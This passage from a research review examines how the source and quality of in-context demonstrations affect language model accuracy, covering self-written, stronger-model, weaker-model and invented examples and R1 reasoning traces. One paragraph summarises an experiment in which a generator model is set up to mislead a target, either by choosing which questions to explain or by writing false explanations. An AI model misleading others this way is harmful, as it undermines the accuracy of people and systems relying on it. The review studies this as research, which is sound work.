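Another of their tests separates the content of rationales from their style. They kept every question and answer but replaced each rationale with a copy of the first, so nearly every demonstration had the wrong rationale. This did no harm with 16 demonstrations. With 128, Qwen3-8B fell from 67.0% to 65.8% and Qwen3-14B from 73.1% to 70.6%, which is 6 and 12 problems out of 479. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations had raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.4 points, and 8.1 of those points remained with the mismatched rationales. The content of the rationales therefore had some effect,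 but most of the gain came from elsewhere in the prompt.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also reports only a small difference between using the model's own correct solution and using one by the larger Qwen3-32B. Those solutions answered the same question the model then faced, so the result doesn't show transfer to new questions. Examples can help even without a stronger model to write them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on ALFWorld, a simulated household, rose from 89% to 94% when Sarukkai and colleagues gave it its own stored records.

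### When self-written examples do worse

Saha and colleagues got the opposite result in 2023. They used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. In each of five rounds, LLaMA-65B picked two questions, then explained and answered them for LLaMA-7B. With these ten demonstrations, LLaMA-7B answered 61.6% of new questions correctly. It scored 57.9% with ten demonstrations that gave answers but no explanations, and 53.9% with ten whose explanations it had written itself, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

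The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Zhao and colleagues supplied correct answers, whereas the demonstrations here contained whatever answer the model writing them predicted. In the same paper's other experiments, LLaMA-7B got about 61% of StrategyQA questions right and LLaMA-65B about 78%. At those rates, LLaMA-7B would put about four wrong answers into ten demonstrations, and LLaMA-65B about two. LLaMA-7B's results with its own demonstrations also got worse over the rounds, while LLaMA-65B's demonstrations helped more at the end than at the start. Saha and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-7B overfitted to its own poor explanations, which is compatible with wrong answers being the cause.

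If that reading is right, a stronger generator is most useful when nobody has the correct answers. Its explanations may be no easier to learn from, but more of them reach the correct answer. However, the sample is small, and standard deviations across runs were as large as 3.7 points.

### Explanations fitted to one target

Saha and colleagues tested whether a generator does better when it writes for a particular target model. In their single-round setting, where the generator explains the test question itself, they prompted LLaMA-65B with human explanations that had previously turned LLaMA-7B's wrong answers into right ones. When LLaMA-65B could explain only a fifth of the questions, the resulting personalised explanations raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). When it explained every question, the difference disappeared.

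It isn't clear that the explanations were personalised, either. One question is whether Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The ordinary explanation describes her as an actress and the university as Ivy League. The personalised one mentions that she attended Princeton, which would help any reader.

The same paper tests a generator set up to mislead, using two models from Google's Flan-T5 family. In one version, the generator gives honest explanations, but only for the questions where it predicts they will do the most harm. When it explained 60% of the questions this way, the target's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.8%, about chance. Explaining a random 60% raised accuracy to 61.0%. In the other version, the researchers gave the generator false explanations to imitate. The target's accuracy was only about 2 points lower than with honest explanations, and still higher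 than with no explanations. Choosing which questions to explain did far more harm than trying to make the explanations false, though a 2023 model may simply have been bad at writing misleading ones. Neither version tests misleading demonstrations for new questions.

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Learn by Teaching for Better Reasoning?*, judge each rationale by the target's results. The generator solves a maths problem 256 times. Each solution then serves as the single demonstration for a target, which attempts three variants of the problem with different numbers, three times each. The solution's score is the share of those nine attempts that succeed. The method then adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

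With GPT-4o as generator and the smaller GPT-4o mini as target, this procedure answered 96.7% of 181 problems correctly, while taking GPT-4o's most common answer gave 91.7%. The procedure improves on the generator's answers only if correct solutions tend to make better demonstrations for the target than wrong ones. The comparison favors the procedure, because scoring the nine attempts requires the correct answers to three nearly identical problems, which a majority vote doesn't use. When the researchers took the practice problems from an ordinary training set instead, the procedure helped only where that set contained very similar problems.

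In their programming experiments, the target adapted the strategy from a correct and efficient solution to the next problem. When the solution had a faulty recurrence, the target copied the fault, and when the solution was correct but slow, the target wrote slow code too. Scoring worked better when the generator and target came from the same family, because the target then followed the demonstration more closely. That supports matching the generator to the target, but close imitation helps only when the solution is good.

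Ning and colleagues also had LLaMA3-70B revise eight examples for spotting false political statements, after seeing which questions target models got wrong when given those examples. After five rounds, LLaMA3-70B's own F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 67.1 with examples revised for three different targets and 64.0 with examples revised for itself alone. Using different target models apparently exposed more kinds of weakness in the examples.

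### A summary in place of the examples

A strong model can infer a rule from examples for a weak model that has trouble doing so. In *Grimoire is All You Need for Enhancing Large Language Models* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 reads labelled examples and writes a guide to the task, called a grimoire.

The experiments tested five weaker target models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo down to the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, on eight classification datasets covering tasks such as sentiment and hate speech.

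The headline gains come from picking the best of a dozen or so guides for each dataset by test score, which a real user couldn't do. Guides picked this way improved Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese open model, by an average of 30 points over no examples and 15 points over four ordinary examples. With an automatic selector, the gains over four examples fell to 9.6 points for Baichuan2-7B, 3.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.1 for LLaMA2-13B, which lost 14 points on one hate-speech dataset.

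GPT-4 also saw more data than the four-example baseline, because it wrote most guides from four examples of each possible label. Guides it wrote from the task description alone still raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average from 70.4% to between 71.3% and 72.1%, while the best single guide raised it to 75.2%. The target models didn't write guides for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit depended on using GPT-4.

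### Small generators and large targets

A weak model's explanation of the test question can make a strong model less accurate. When Saha and colleagues had LLaMA-65B answer StrategyQA questions using LLaMA-7B's explanations, its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.1%. Worked examples from a weak model are less risky because the strong model still does its own reasoning on the new question, and two methods use small models to write worked examples for large ones.

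*Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (Krishna, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents AMPLIFY, which uses GPT-2 or BERT, models with little more than 100 million parameters that can't write a useful rationale themselves. The method calculates how strongly each word in an example affects the small model's score for the correct label. It puts the five with the strongest effect into a fixed sentence stating that these key words are important clues to that label. This sentence serves as the rationale in a prompt for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

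On Snarks, a test of recognising sarcasm, GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% with plain answers, 69.4% with human rationales and 91.6% with AMPLIFY. On CommonsenseQA, AMPLIFY's gain over plain answers was only 2.2 points. All the Snarks scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that the test had 36 questions, so the gain of almost 17 points would be six more correct answers. AMPLIFY also chooses its examples from questions that the large model got wrong, while the baselines use ordinary ones. The choice of examples may therefore explain part of the gain that Krishna and colleagues credit to the key words.

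Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues (2025), in *GRAD*, train the generator to write demonstrations for a target model whose weights stay fixed. Given the test question, it writes two short demonstrations within 300 tokens. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator when the target gives a correct, complete answer and assigns that answer a high probability, with a further reward for producing enough demonstrations. In the table, the target is always Qwen2.5-14B, and the scores are percentages.

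| Test | No examples | Its own, untrained | Trained 3B generator | Trained 7B generator | Trained 14B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured word problems | 30.5 | 34.0 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| MathQA (selection) | 27.7 | 43.8 | 51.2 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Basic maths | 58.9 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| MMLU (science and logic) | 48.3 | 59.8 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 65.3 |

The trained 7B generator's examples beat those the untrained target wrote for itself on all three maths tests in the table, but not on MMLU, which was furthest from the generator's training data. (The paper also lists GSM8K, but its figures for the two small generators are identical to those for basic maths, which looks like a copying error.) Training clearly mattered more than size on the maths tests. It is harder to tell what the generators learned, because Gabouj and colleagues cut off the target's answers at 256 tokens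 and gave no accuracy reward for answers that ran over.

That limit seems to have greatly lowered Qwen2.5-14B's scores. Without examples it scored 72.8% on GSM8K, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.9%, and on MathQA it trailed the 7B model by 17 points. A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be that much worse at arithmetic. In the paper's length data, the trained generators' demonstrations led to shorter answers and fewer cut-offs. On ARC, a science test where Qwen2.5-14B already scored 91.1% without examples, demonstrations from the trained 14B generator added half a point. Much of the gain in the table may therefore come from small models' demonstrations shortening the large model's answers. Repeating the comparison without the limit would show how much of the gain remains.

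## Experiments with invented problems and with problems that carry no answers

The experiments that change who writes the examples mostly take their questions from an existing dataset. But someone with a new task may have only a description of it and a few unanswered questions. A model can then write the example questions too, which leaves open who should answer them and whether they need answers at all.

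### From a task to a set of practice questions

The simplest way to get new questions is to ask a model to write them. Given the egg problem and a sentence describing the task, it can write problems about paint tins or ferry trips. It can also start with an answer and write a problem that fits it, or imitate a few real examples if they exist. A list of topics helps keep it from repeating the same problem.

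If the generator invents the questions and also answers them, the target gets complete demonstrations, including any mistakes in them. If the target answers them instead, the generator contributes only the questions, and any mistakes are ones the target would probably make anyway. Problems without answers avoid wrong solutions, but the target has only the questions to learn from.

Most of the published methods use one model for every step, so they test a model on examples whose questions and answers it wrote itself.

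### One model as generator and target

In *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write its own demonstrations. Before classifying each film review, GPT-J wrote eight new reviews to match given sentiments, then used them as examples. The method beat zero-shot prompting on all four classification tasks. On the two sentiment tasks, eight invented examples worked better than up to five real ones, so Kim and colleagues estimate that an invented example is worth about 0.6 of a real one. That estimate favours the invented examples, because GPT-J was given the test review when writing them, while the real ones were drawn at random. When GPT-J was given only the sentiment, its examples helped less.

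Starting from a label works only when there is a short list of possible labels. Chen and colleagues' method, Self-ICL, needs only the test question and a task description. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote three similar questions, answered each without examples, and then answered the test question with those three questions and answers in its prompt. The table shows the percentage it got right, without writing out its reasoning, on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection that was difficult for models of the time.

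| Task | No examples | Three invented | Three real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 tasks | 50.8 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| Navigate (do these steps lead back to the start?) | 49.2 | 68.0 | 52.8 |
| Ruin Names (which misspelt name is funny?) | 54.4 | 66.4 | 84.0 |
| Temporal Sequences (when was this person free?) | 57.6 | 35.6 | 39.2 |

Invented examples worked better than no examples on 18 tasks, and their average gain was two thirds of the gain from real examples. Chen and colleagues report that Self-ICL matched real examples only when it used step-by-step reasoning, which the real examples apparently lacked.

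On Temporal Sequences, real examples did nearly as much harm as invented ones, so invention can't be the main cause of the harm. On Ruin Names, real examples helped far more. The right answers there depend on what the question writers found funny, which InstructGPT could hardly work out from a single question.

With GPT-3.5, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and some of the score changes seem to reflect changes in the format of its answers. Web of Lies is a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 50%, but GPT-3.5 scored 15.2% without examples and 38.4% with invented ones. On Causal Judgement, also a yes-or-no task, its score fell from 42.3% to 12.3%. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 often ignored the formatting instructions.

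Self-ICL is also expensive because the model writes and answers new questions for every test question. The InstructGPT runs cost $118, compared with $15 without examples and $50 with real examples.

In *Synthetic Prompting*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) gave InstructGPT a topic word and a target number of steps. It wrote a solution as a short program and then a question to match, because writing them in this order makes the question more likely to have an answer. InstructGPT then solved each question three times, and the researchers discarded the question unless at least two of the answers agreed. After 1,000 rounds, they sorted the remaining examples into eight groups by meaning and took the one with the longest solution from each.

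Inventing examples from four real ones raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K from 73.1% to 75.3%. Eight long examples from GSM8K's training set did better, at 77.0%. On Repeat Copy, a test of following instructions about repeating words, the score rose from 71.9% to 87.5% with two starting examples. That test has only 32 questions, so the gain is five more correct answers.

Other same-model studies from 2023 also had positive results. Li, Wang and Li found in *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* that self-written demonstrations did about as well as hand-written ones, and Yang, Ma and Wei found in *Auto-ICL* that model-written examples and instructions did better. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) used Gemini 1.5 models, which can read very long prompts. When a task had too few real examples to fill the prompt, adding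 invented ones that had passed a quality filter improved results by about 5%.

### When the invented questions are poor

Shao and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. The table shows results on GSM8K with four starting examples.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Sound demonstrations | Average steps per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 73.1 | – | – |
| Full method | 75.3 | 8 of 8 | 12.5 |
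| No topic word | 73.2 | 8 of 8 | 13.4 |
| No target number of steps | 72.0 | 7 of 8 | 7.6 |
| No solution before the question | 73.8 | 3 of 8 | 12.3 |

Without topic words, five of the eight questions were about discounts or taxes, and the gain disappeared even though every solution was correct. Without a target number of steps, the questions became easier, and accuracy fell below that of the starting examples alone. Flawed questions did less damage than one might expect. When InstructGPT wrote the question first, five of the eight questions were flawed, and four of those had no answer, yet it still scored 73.8%.

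GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The evidence on variety is stronger for Colored Objects, a test with 2,000 questions about the colours and positions of objects. With two starting examples, dropping the topic words lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 80.2%, below the 82.7% from the starting examples alone. These demonstrations included solutions, but removing the solutions wouldn't make the questions any more varied or harder.

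Example questions can also be too similar to the test question. When Chen and colleagues deleted the words "new", "diverse" and "creative" from the Self-ICL prompt, the invented questions became more like the test question, and accuracy fell. Chung and colleagues used real questions and found that on reasoning tasks, averaged over five models, demonstrations whose questions most resembled the test question did worse than those whose questions resembled it least. Problems that look alike can need different methods, so a generator that imitates the test question may produce problems that share its vocabulary but need a different procedure.

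It is harder to notice when rare cases are missing. Suppose one packing problem in a hundred has a twist, such as boxes sold only in pairs. A random set of 64 real problems has a 53% chance of containing no such case ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$), and a set of 300 has a 5% chance. If the generator never writes about paired boxes, thousands of invented problems won't help. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* found that 64 examples usually spanned over 80% of the full dataset's volume in a space where similar texts lie close together. But those examples were real, and even a set that spans most of that volume can lack a particular rare case.

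A stronger generator may write more varied questions. In *TuneShift-KD* (2026), GPT-4o is given five examples and writes 20 more, which other models answer. An earlier method had the target write the questions, but the researchers found that they varied very little, even over many rounds. But the researchers used the questions for fine-tuning, so their work doesn't show how much such questions help a target when placed in its prompt. *Self-Evolving GPT* (2024) also lists low diversity among the faults of methods like Self-ICL, along with noise and wrong formatting.

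### Leaving out the answers

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal and colleagues put problems in the prompt without their solutions. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) reports that this could improve performance substantially. The result fits the Bayesian account, in which the wording of a question is evidence about the task even without an answer.

It also suggests that the model already had the ability. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* points out that a model may be recovering a task from its training data, although problems without answers could in principle help with an unseen task if training leaves the model few plausible interpretations of it. Either way, problems alone should help most when they make clear what counts as an answer. A list of packing problems does this, but a list of film reviews, however long, doesn't show the target model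 whether to give the sentiment, a star rating or the genre.

A few labelled examples could settle it, and two theoretical papers study such mixtures. Liu and Yang consider a simple classification problem with $N$ labelled and $M$ unlabelled examples. They measure excess risk, which is how much worse a classifier does than the best possible one. With labelled examples alone, no method can make this shrink faster than the rate on the left. Their method achieves the rate on the right:

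$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{against} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{N + \mathrm{poly}(M)}},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(M)$ is a quantity that grows as a power of $M$. Intuitively, the unlabelled points show where the groups lie, and the labelled ones show which group is which.

Not every model can use this information. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) studies points from two overlapping clusters. A one-layer attention model learns the best possible classifier when every example is labelled, but it gains nothing from unlabelled examples. The theory also assumes that the unlabelled points come from the real task. If a generator invents them and puts the clusters in the wrong places, they could presumably make the target model perform worse.

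### Model-written answers to real questions

Using real questions avoids the limited variety of questions a model invents, but real questions may come without worked solutions. Agarwal and colleagues had a model solve questions with known answers and put only the solutions that reached the right answer into the prompt. They called this "reinforced" in-context learning.

Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, measured the effect of filtering out incorrect solutions. For each of 16 BBH tasks, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a set of 75 questions with known answers. Average accuracy was 74.2% with the questions and bare answers in the prompt, 74.1% with the model's own unchecked solutions added, and 79.6% with only the correct solutions.

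As a side effect, the filter removes the problems the model finds hard. One way to keep them is to give the model the right answer and ask it to fill in the steps. This method scored 78.7% on average, so losing the hard problems seems not to have mattered much. But on a task about closing brackets in the right order, the model scored 55.5% with solutions it had found itself and only 24.5% with solutions written to fit a given answer. It may be easy to write plausible steps towards a known string of brackets without following the procedure that produces it.

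Reasoning doesn't always help, even when its conclusions are right. On film recommendations, bare answers scored 75.0% and correct solutions 65.2%.

Wan and colleagues then searched for the subset of solutions that worked best on the labelled questions, had Gemini solve the questions again with that subset in its prompt, and repeated the process. This raised the average to 87.1%. On one task, fewer than 20 well-chosen examples did almost as well as all 42. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, methods for selecting examples rarely beat a random choice, but those methods used features such as similarity and difficulty, while Wan and colleagues tested sets of examples and kept what worked. The same approach could choose among a strong generator's examples by their effect on a weak target, if some labelled questions are available.

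A model can label questions itself when their answers aren't known. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) describes a model that uses a few examples with real labels to label a larger set. Both sets of labelled examples then go into the prompt. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) has a model answer many unlabelled questions jointly, and reports results close to those with true labels.

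Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, borrowed examples from other tasks. For instance, the model might see a solved common-sense question before labelling a science question. They had the model label each question ten times, with an example from a different task each time, and took a majority vote. Eight questions labelled this way then served as demonstrations for the same model. The table shows average accuracy over five tasks.

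| Model | True labels | Labels made without examples | Labels made with examples from other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 47.6 | 26.9 | 48.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 62.1 | 40.6 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 75.3 |

The large gains for the LLaMA models probably come mostly from examples showing them the answer format. Without examples, LLaMA-2 7B scored 4.6%, 4.2% and 8.0% on three multiple-choice tests where guessing would give about 25%. It must have been writing something other than the letter of an option, and such answers are useless as labels in demonstrations. An example from almost any multiple-choice test shows that the answer should be a letter. GPT-3.5 had less of this problem, and the source of its labels made little difference.

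### Generated examples in place of a dataset

A generator can also learn from a labelled dataset and then write a small set of examples to replace it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *In-context Learning Demonstration Generation with Text Distillation*, call their version DDG. They train a small classifier on real data and on the generator's examples, and compare the gradients, which are the directions in which each set of texts would change the classifier's weights. Training then adjusts the generator until its examples push the weights in nearly the same direction as the real data. (The paper also uses the words "teacher" and "student", but for two copies of the classifier, one of which is a running average of the other.)

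The target models never take part in this training. With LLaMA-2-7B as the target, DDG scored 83.3% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, while the best method for selecting real examples scored 66.4%. But the researchers used only 50 test questions and took the other methods' scores from other papers, so differences in prompts or test questions could explain part of the gap. On BANKING77, the set of bank-customer queries, they used 500 test questions, and LLaMA-2-7B scored 86.4% with generated examples and 77.2% with real ones at the longest prompt length.

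Training raised the accuracy achieved with the generator's examples on SST2, a set of film-review sentences, from 53.3%, which is about chance, to 97.3%. DDG is therefore better evidence that a short prompt can hold much of a dataset's information than that a strong model can pass on knowledge of its own.

### Strong generators and weak targets

The table shows which model did what in the main experiments.

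| Study | Questions from | Answers from | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-J | Labels fixed in advance | GPT-J |
| Chen and colleagues | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | InstructGPT |
| Shao and colleagues | InstructGPT | InstructGPT | InstructGPT |
| Wan and colleagues | Dataset | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | Dataset | The target | LLaMA-2 or GPT-3.5 |
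| Wang, Yang and colleagues | Trained generator | Trained generator | LLaMA-2-7B and others |
| Gabouj and colleagues | Trained 3B or 7B model | Trained 3B or 7B model | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Chung and colleagues | Dataset | Qwen 14B models | 8B models |

None of these studies has a strong model invent questions for a weaker model to read in its prompt. Only Chung and colleagues have a stronger model write examples for a weaker one, and their questions are real. Gabouj and colleagues have a small model invent questions for a large one.

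The same-model studies can't fill that gap. They show that a model can gain from questions it invented and answered itself, so some of the benefit needs no outside knowledge. But they can't show whether a stronger model's questions would be better, or too hard for the target to learn from. They also provide little evidence about passed-on errors, because a model's mistakes on its own practice questions tend to be ones it would make on the test anyway. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but some may be new to the target and lead it to miss questions it used to get right.

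A direct experiment would have a strong and a weak model each write a set of questions and then answer both sets. The weak model would take the same test with each of the four resulting sets of demonstrations, and with each list of questions alone. If the strong model's questions helped even when the weak model had answered them, the benefit would come from the choice of questions. If only the strong model's answers helped, regardless of which model wrote the questions, the benefit would come from the solutions. Both models would have to write their questions and answers before seeing the test, so that neither could include solutions to the test problems in its demonstrations.

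## Experiments that give long reasoning traces to models that already reason

A generator such as DeepSeek-R1 can write long reasoning traces instead of short rationales. But many target models now reason step by step without any examples, so examples have less to add. Two studies from 2025 gave such models R1's solutions as examples. The solutions made little difference in one study and lowered accuracy in the other.

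### R1's solutions as examples for Qwen2.5

Cheng and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 high-school competition problems. These models solve problems step by step but, unlike R1, don't write a long trace first. The examples were solutions by R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family. In one example, R1 takes several paragraphs, and rereads the question, to work out how long two people need to finish a 360-piece puzzle at 6 pieces a minute. Because R1's solutions were long, the researchers used at most four per prompt.

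Every prompt, with or without examples, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The strong models' solutions generally worked better than eight ordinary examples, but seldom better than no examples. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which did better on MATH with six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max than without examples. The target models did not start to check their own work the way R1 does.

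The researchers then replaced half of the words in the example solutions with "XXX", replaced all of them, or shuffled them. In most settings accuracy barely changed, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes scored slightly higher with half the words replaced. They left the example questions intact, so this test concerns only the solutions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples, but in their data, a model's answers can change with almost no change in its score. LLaMA3.1-8B missed 183 GSM8K questions without examples and 182 with eight ordinary ones. Only 91 questions were missed both times, so half of the mistakes it made with examples were new. Small changes to a prompt can also shift answers, so this isn't evidence that the model copied errors from the examples.

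### The scoring flaw and the weaker targets

Cheng and colleagues found a flaw in GSM8K scoring that explains why examples had seemed to help such models. In one case a model put the correct answer, 6, in a box, but the software read a later number, 12, and marked the answer wrong.

Once the scoring script read the boxed answer, zero-shot prompting beat every prompt with examples. That comparison was uneven because the researchers corrected only the zero-shot scores. After they corrected all the scores in later tests, eight examples still did about as well as none, or worse, with most ways of choosing them. The test that removes parts of the examples in stages also used the old script. Accuracy fell at each stage and returned to the zero-shot level when nothing was left. The test therefore measures how much each part of an example helped the script find the answer, and is little evidence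 about reasoning.

With corrected scoring, ordinary examples clearly helped some weaker models (LLaMA3.2-1B and the older LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B), but not LLaMA3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. Better formatting can't easily explain these gains, so the examples probably supplied steps that the weaker models had trouble producing.

A strong generator might have helped these weaker models more, but Cheng and colleagues gave their best examples, the solutions by R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, only to the three larger Qwen2.5 models, which needed them least. The earlier comparison of short rationales by Zhao and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because Llama2-7B's very low scores with strong generators may reflect unreadable answers.

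### Closely matched traces on harder problems

DeepSeek advised against few-shot prompts for R1. Its 2025 paper on the model reported that such prompts consistently lowered performance, according to a summary in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek's paper did not state what prompt it used for comparison. Few-shot prompts may have lowered performance because the usual demonstrations were worse than what R1 could write unaided.

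Wang and colleagues tested that explanation in *From Harm to Help* by using R1's own traces as examples. They gave the examples to three small Qwen3 models and to two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained to reason on R1's output. The tests were AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 with solutions.

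On both tests, every model did worse with examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a drop of 6 to 16 points is two to five problems. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a study of training methods, reports an uncertainty of about 13 to 16 points either way on 59 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. Chance could therefore explain one model's drop with a single example. It is less likely to explain why five models all got worse on two tests, although they all answered the same questions.

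The result is especially surprising for the two models trained on R1's output. If examples act like a brief round of training, or are easier to use when their style is familiar, these two models should have gained the most.

Running out of context may explain part of the largest drops. The traces in the AIME examples averaged 6,142 tokens and the final answers 751, so three examples take up about 21,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues set a maximum context of 32,000 tokens, which leaves about 11,000 for the target's own reasoning, and some of R1's traces for similar problems ran to almost 14,000. The GPQA examples were about half as long, and the drops there were smaller. Wang and colleagues don't report how many answers hit the limit. But with one example the target still had about 25,000 tokens, so the limit is a poor explanation for the drops in that setting.

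### Copied steps and missed strategies

Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of mistake. In the first, the target treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from it. One example problem was to find two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question was about eight-digit numbers that use the same digits and are divisible by 22. The target concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The researchers present this as a misapplied step.

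That conclusion is correct. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums is even. Divisibility by 11 also requires it to be a multiple of 11, which leaves 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible total is 10, so the difference must be 0. The target may have copied the step without a proper reason, but if it got the problem wrong, the cause was something else, such as not requiring the last digit to be even.

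The other kind of mistake is failing to extract the example's strategy and apply it. In one case, the example calculated how far an unstable particle travels before it decays by finding its lifetime at rest, lengthening that to allow for time dilation, and then working out the distance. The test question needed the same three steps, but the target left out time dilation. In another case, the question was about choosing chairs in a row so that no chosen chair has chosen chairs on both sides. The target used the example's rule instead, which ruled out choosing any two neighbouring chairs. This second mistake could equally count as copying.

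These are selected cases, and Wang and colleagues don't count how often each kind occurs. They ran one test that separates harm to the target's reasoning from direct harm to its final answer. The target wrote its reasoning with an example in the prompt, then answered from the question and that reasoning alone. Accuracy was higher than when the example stayed in the prompt but lower than without examples, so at least some of the damage must have been in the reasoning.

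### Extracting an insight and withholding the trace

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Insight-to-Solve, has the target work through an example in three steps:

1. It reads the example question and the new question, and lists how they are alike and how they differ, without solving either.
2. It reads the example's trace and writes down the ideas that should carry over.
3. It solves the new question with the comparison and those ideas in its prompt, but without the trace.

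For the egg problem, the comparison might be that both questions ask how many containers are needed to hold a number of things, and the insight might be that a remainder needs one more container. The target then solves the egg problem without the worked solution about vans. A longer version, I2S+, adds rounds in which the target suggests corrections to its own reasoning, reviews them and applies the best one.

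The method reversed the losses. It takes more computation than a single answer, so the table also shows results for answering each question several times without examples and taking the most common answer. Scores are percentages.

| Target | Test | One answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | AIME | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-distilled 14B | AIME | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
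| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |
| R1-distilled 7B | GPQA | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 55.7 | 55.2 |
| R1-distilled 14B | GPQA | 59.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA | 39.0 | 40.1 | 40.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

The basic method raised AIME scores by 4 to 6 points, but a vote of three gave about 60% of that gain on average. Its advantage over the vote was 1 to 3 points on AIME, which is less than one problem, and at most 0.2 points on GPQA. I2S+ did slightly worse than a vote of 32 on AIME for all three targets, but better on GPQA for two of them.

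Voting only roughly controls for the extra computation. Wang and colleagues matched the number of times the target reads the question but not the number of tokens it generates, and a vote of three needs three full solutions. A better control would run the same steps without an example, or with an unrelated one, but the study includes neither. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without any example, scored 56.7% on AIME with the 14B target, above the basic method's 54.0%, but did worse than the basic method with the other two targets.

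GPT-4.1 gained the most, rising from 34% to 48% on AIME. It has no built-in reasoning stage, so working in several rounds might have helped it even without R1's trace. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, gained 2.7 points, again less than one problem is worth.

### Added text that shortens reasoning

A long example might also do harm just because it is long. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and told the models that this was old data. They then replaced the Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs. The table gives accuracy and the average number of reasoning tokens, rounded to the nearest hundred.

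| Target | Text before the problem | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 73.8% | 24,200 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Shakespeare | 64.0% | 11,900 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Lemmas and proofs | 63.5% | 11,100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 74.5% | 28,800 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Shakespeare | 67.8% | 16,400 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Lemmas and proofs | 68.0% | 15,500 |

Both models wrote far less reasoning and got fewer problems right, and mathematical text was no better than plays. On easier problems, even a few hundred extra tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%.

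The setting closest to a demonstration was a chat in which the model had already dealt with one unrelated problem. In this setting, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote 74% less reasoning on GPQA and scored about 1 point lower, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 58% less and scored 8 points lower.

The traces were shorter mostly because the model checked its answers less. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, Qwen3-32B reached a first candidate answer 12% sooner with the plays in its prompt, but wrote 36% less reasoning after that point. To test whether the added text itself caused this, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from finished traces and had the model write 64 new ones. The model ended its reasoning 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time on the same traces when 16,000 tokens of extra text came first.

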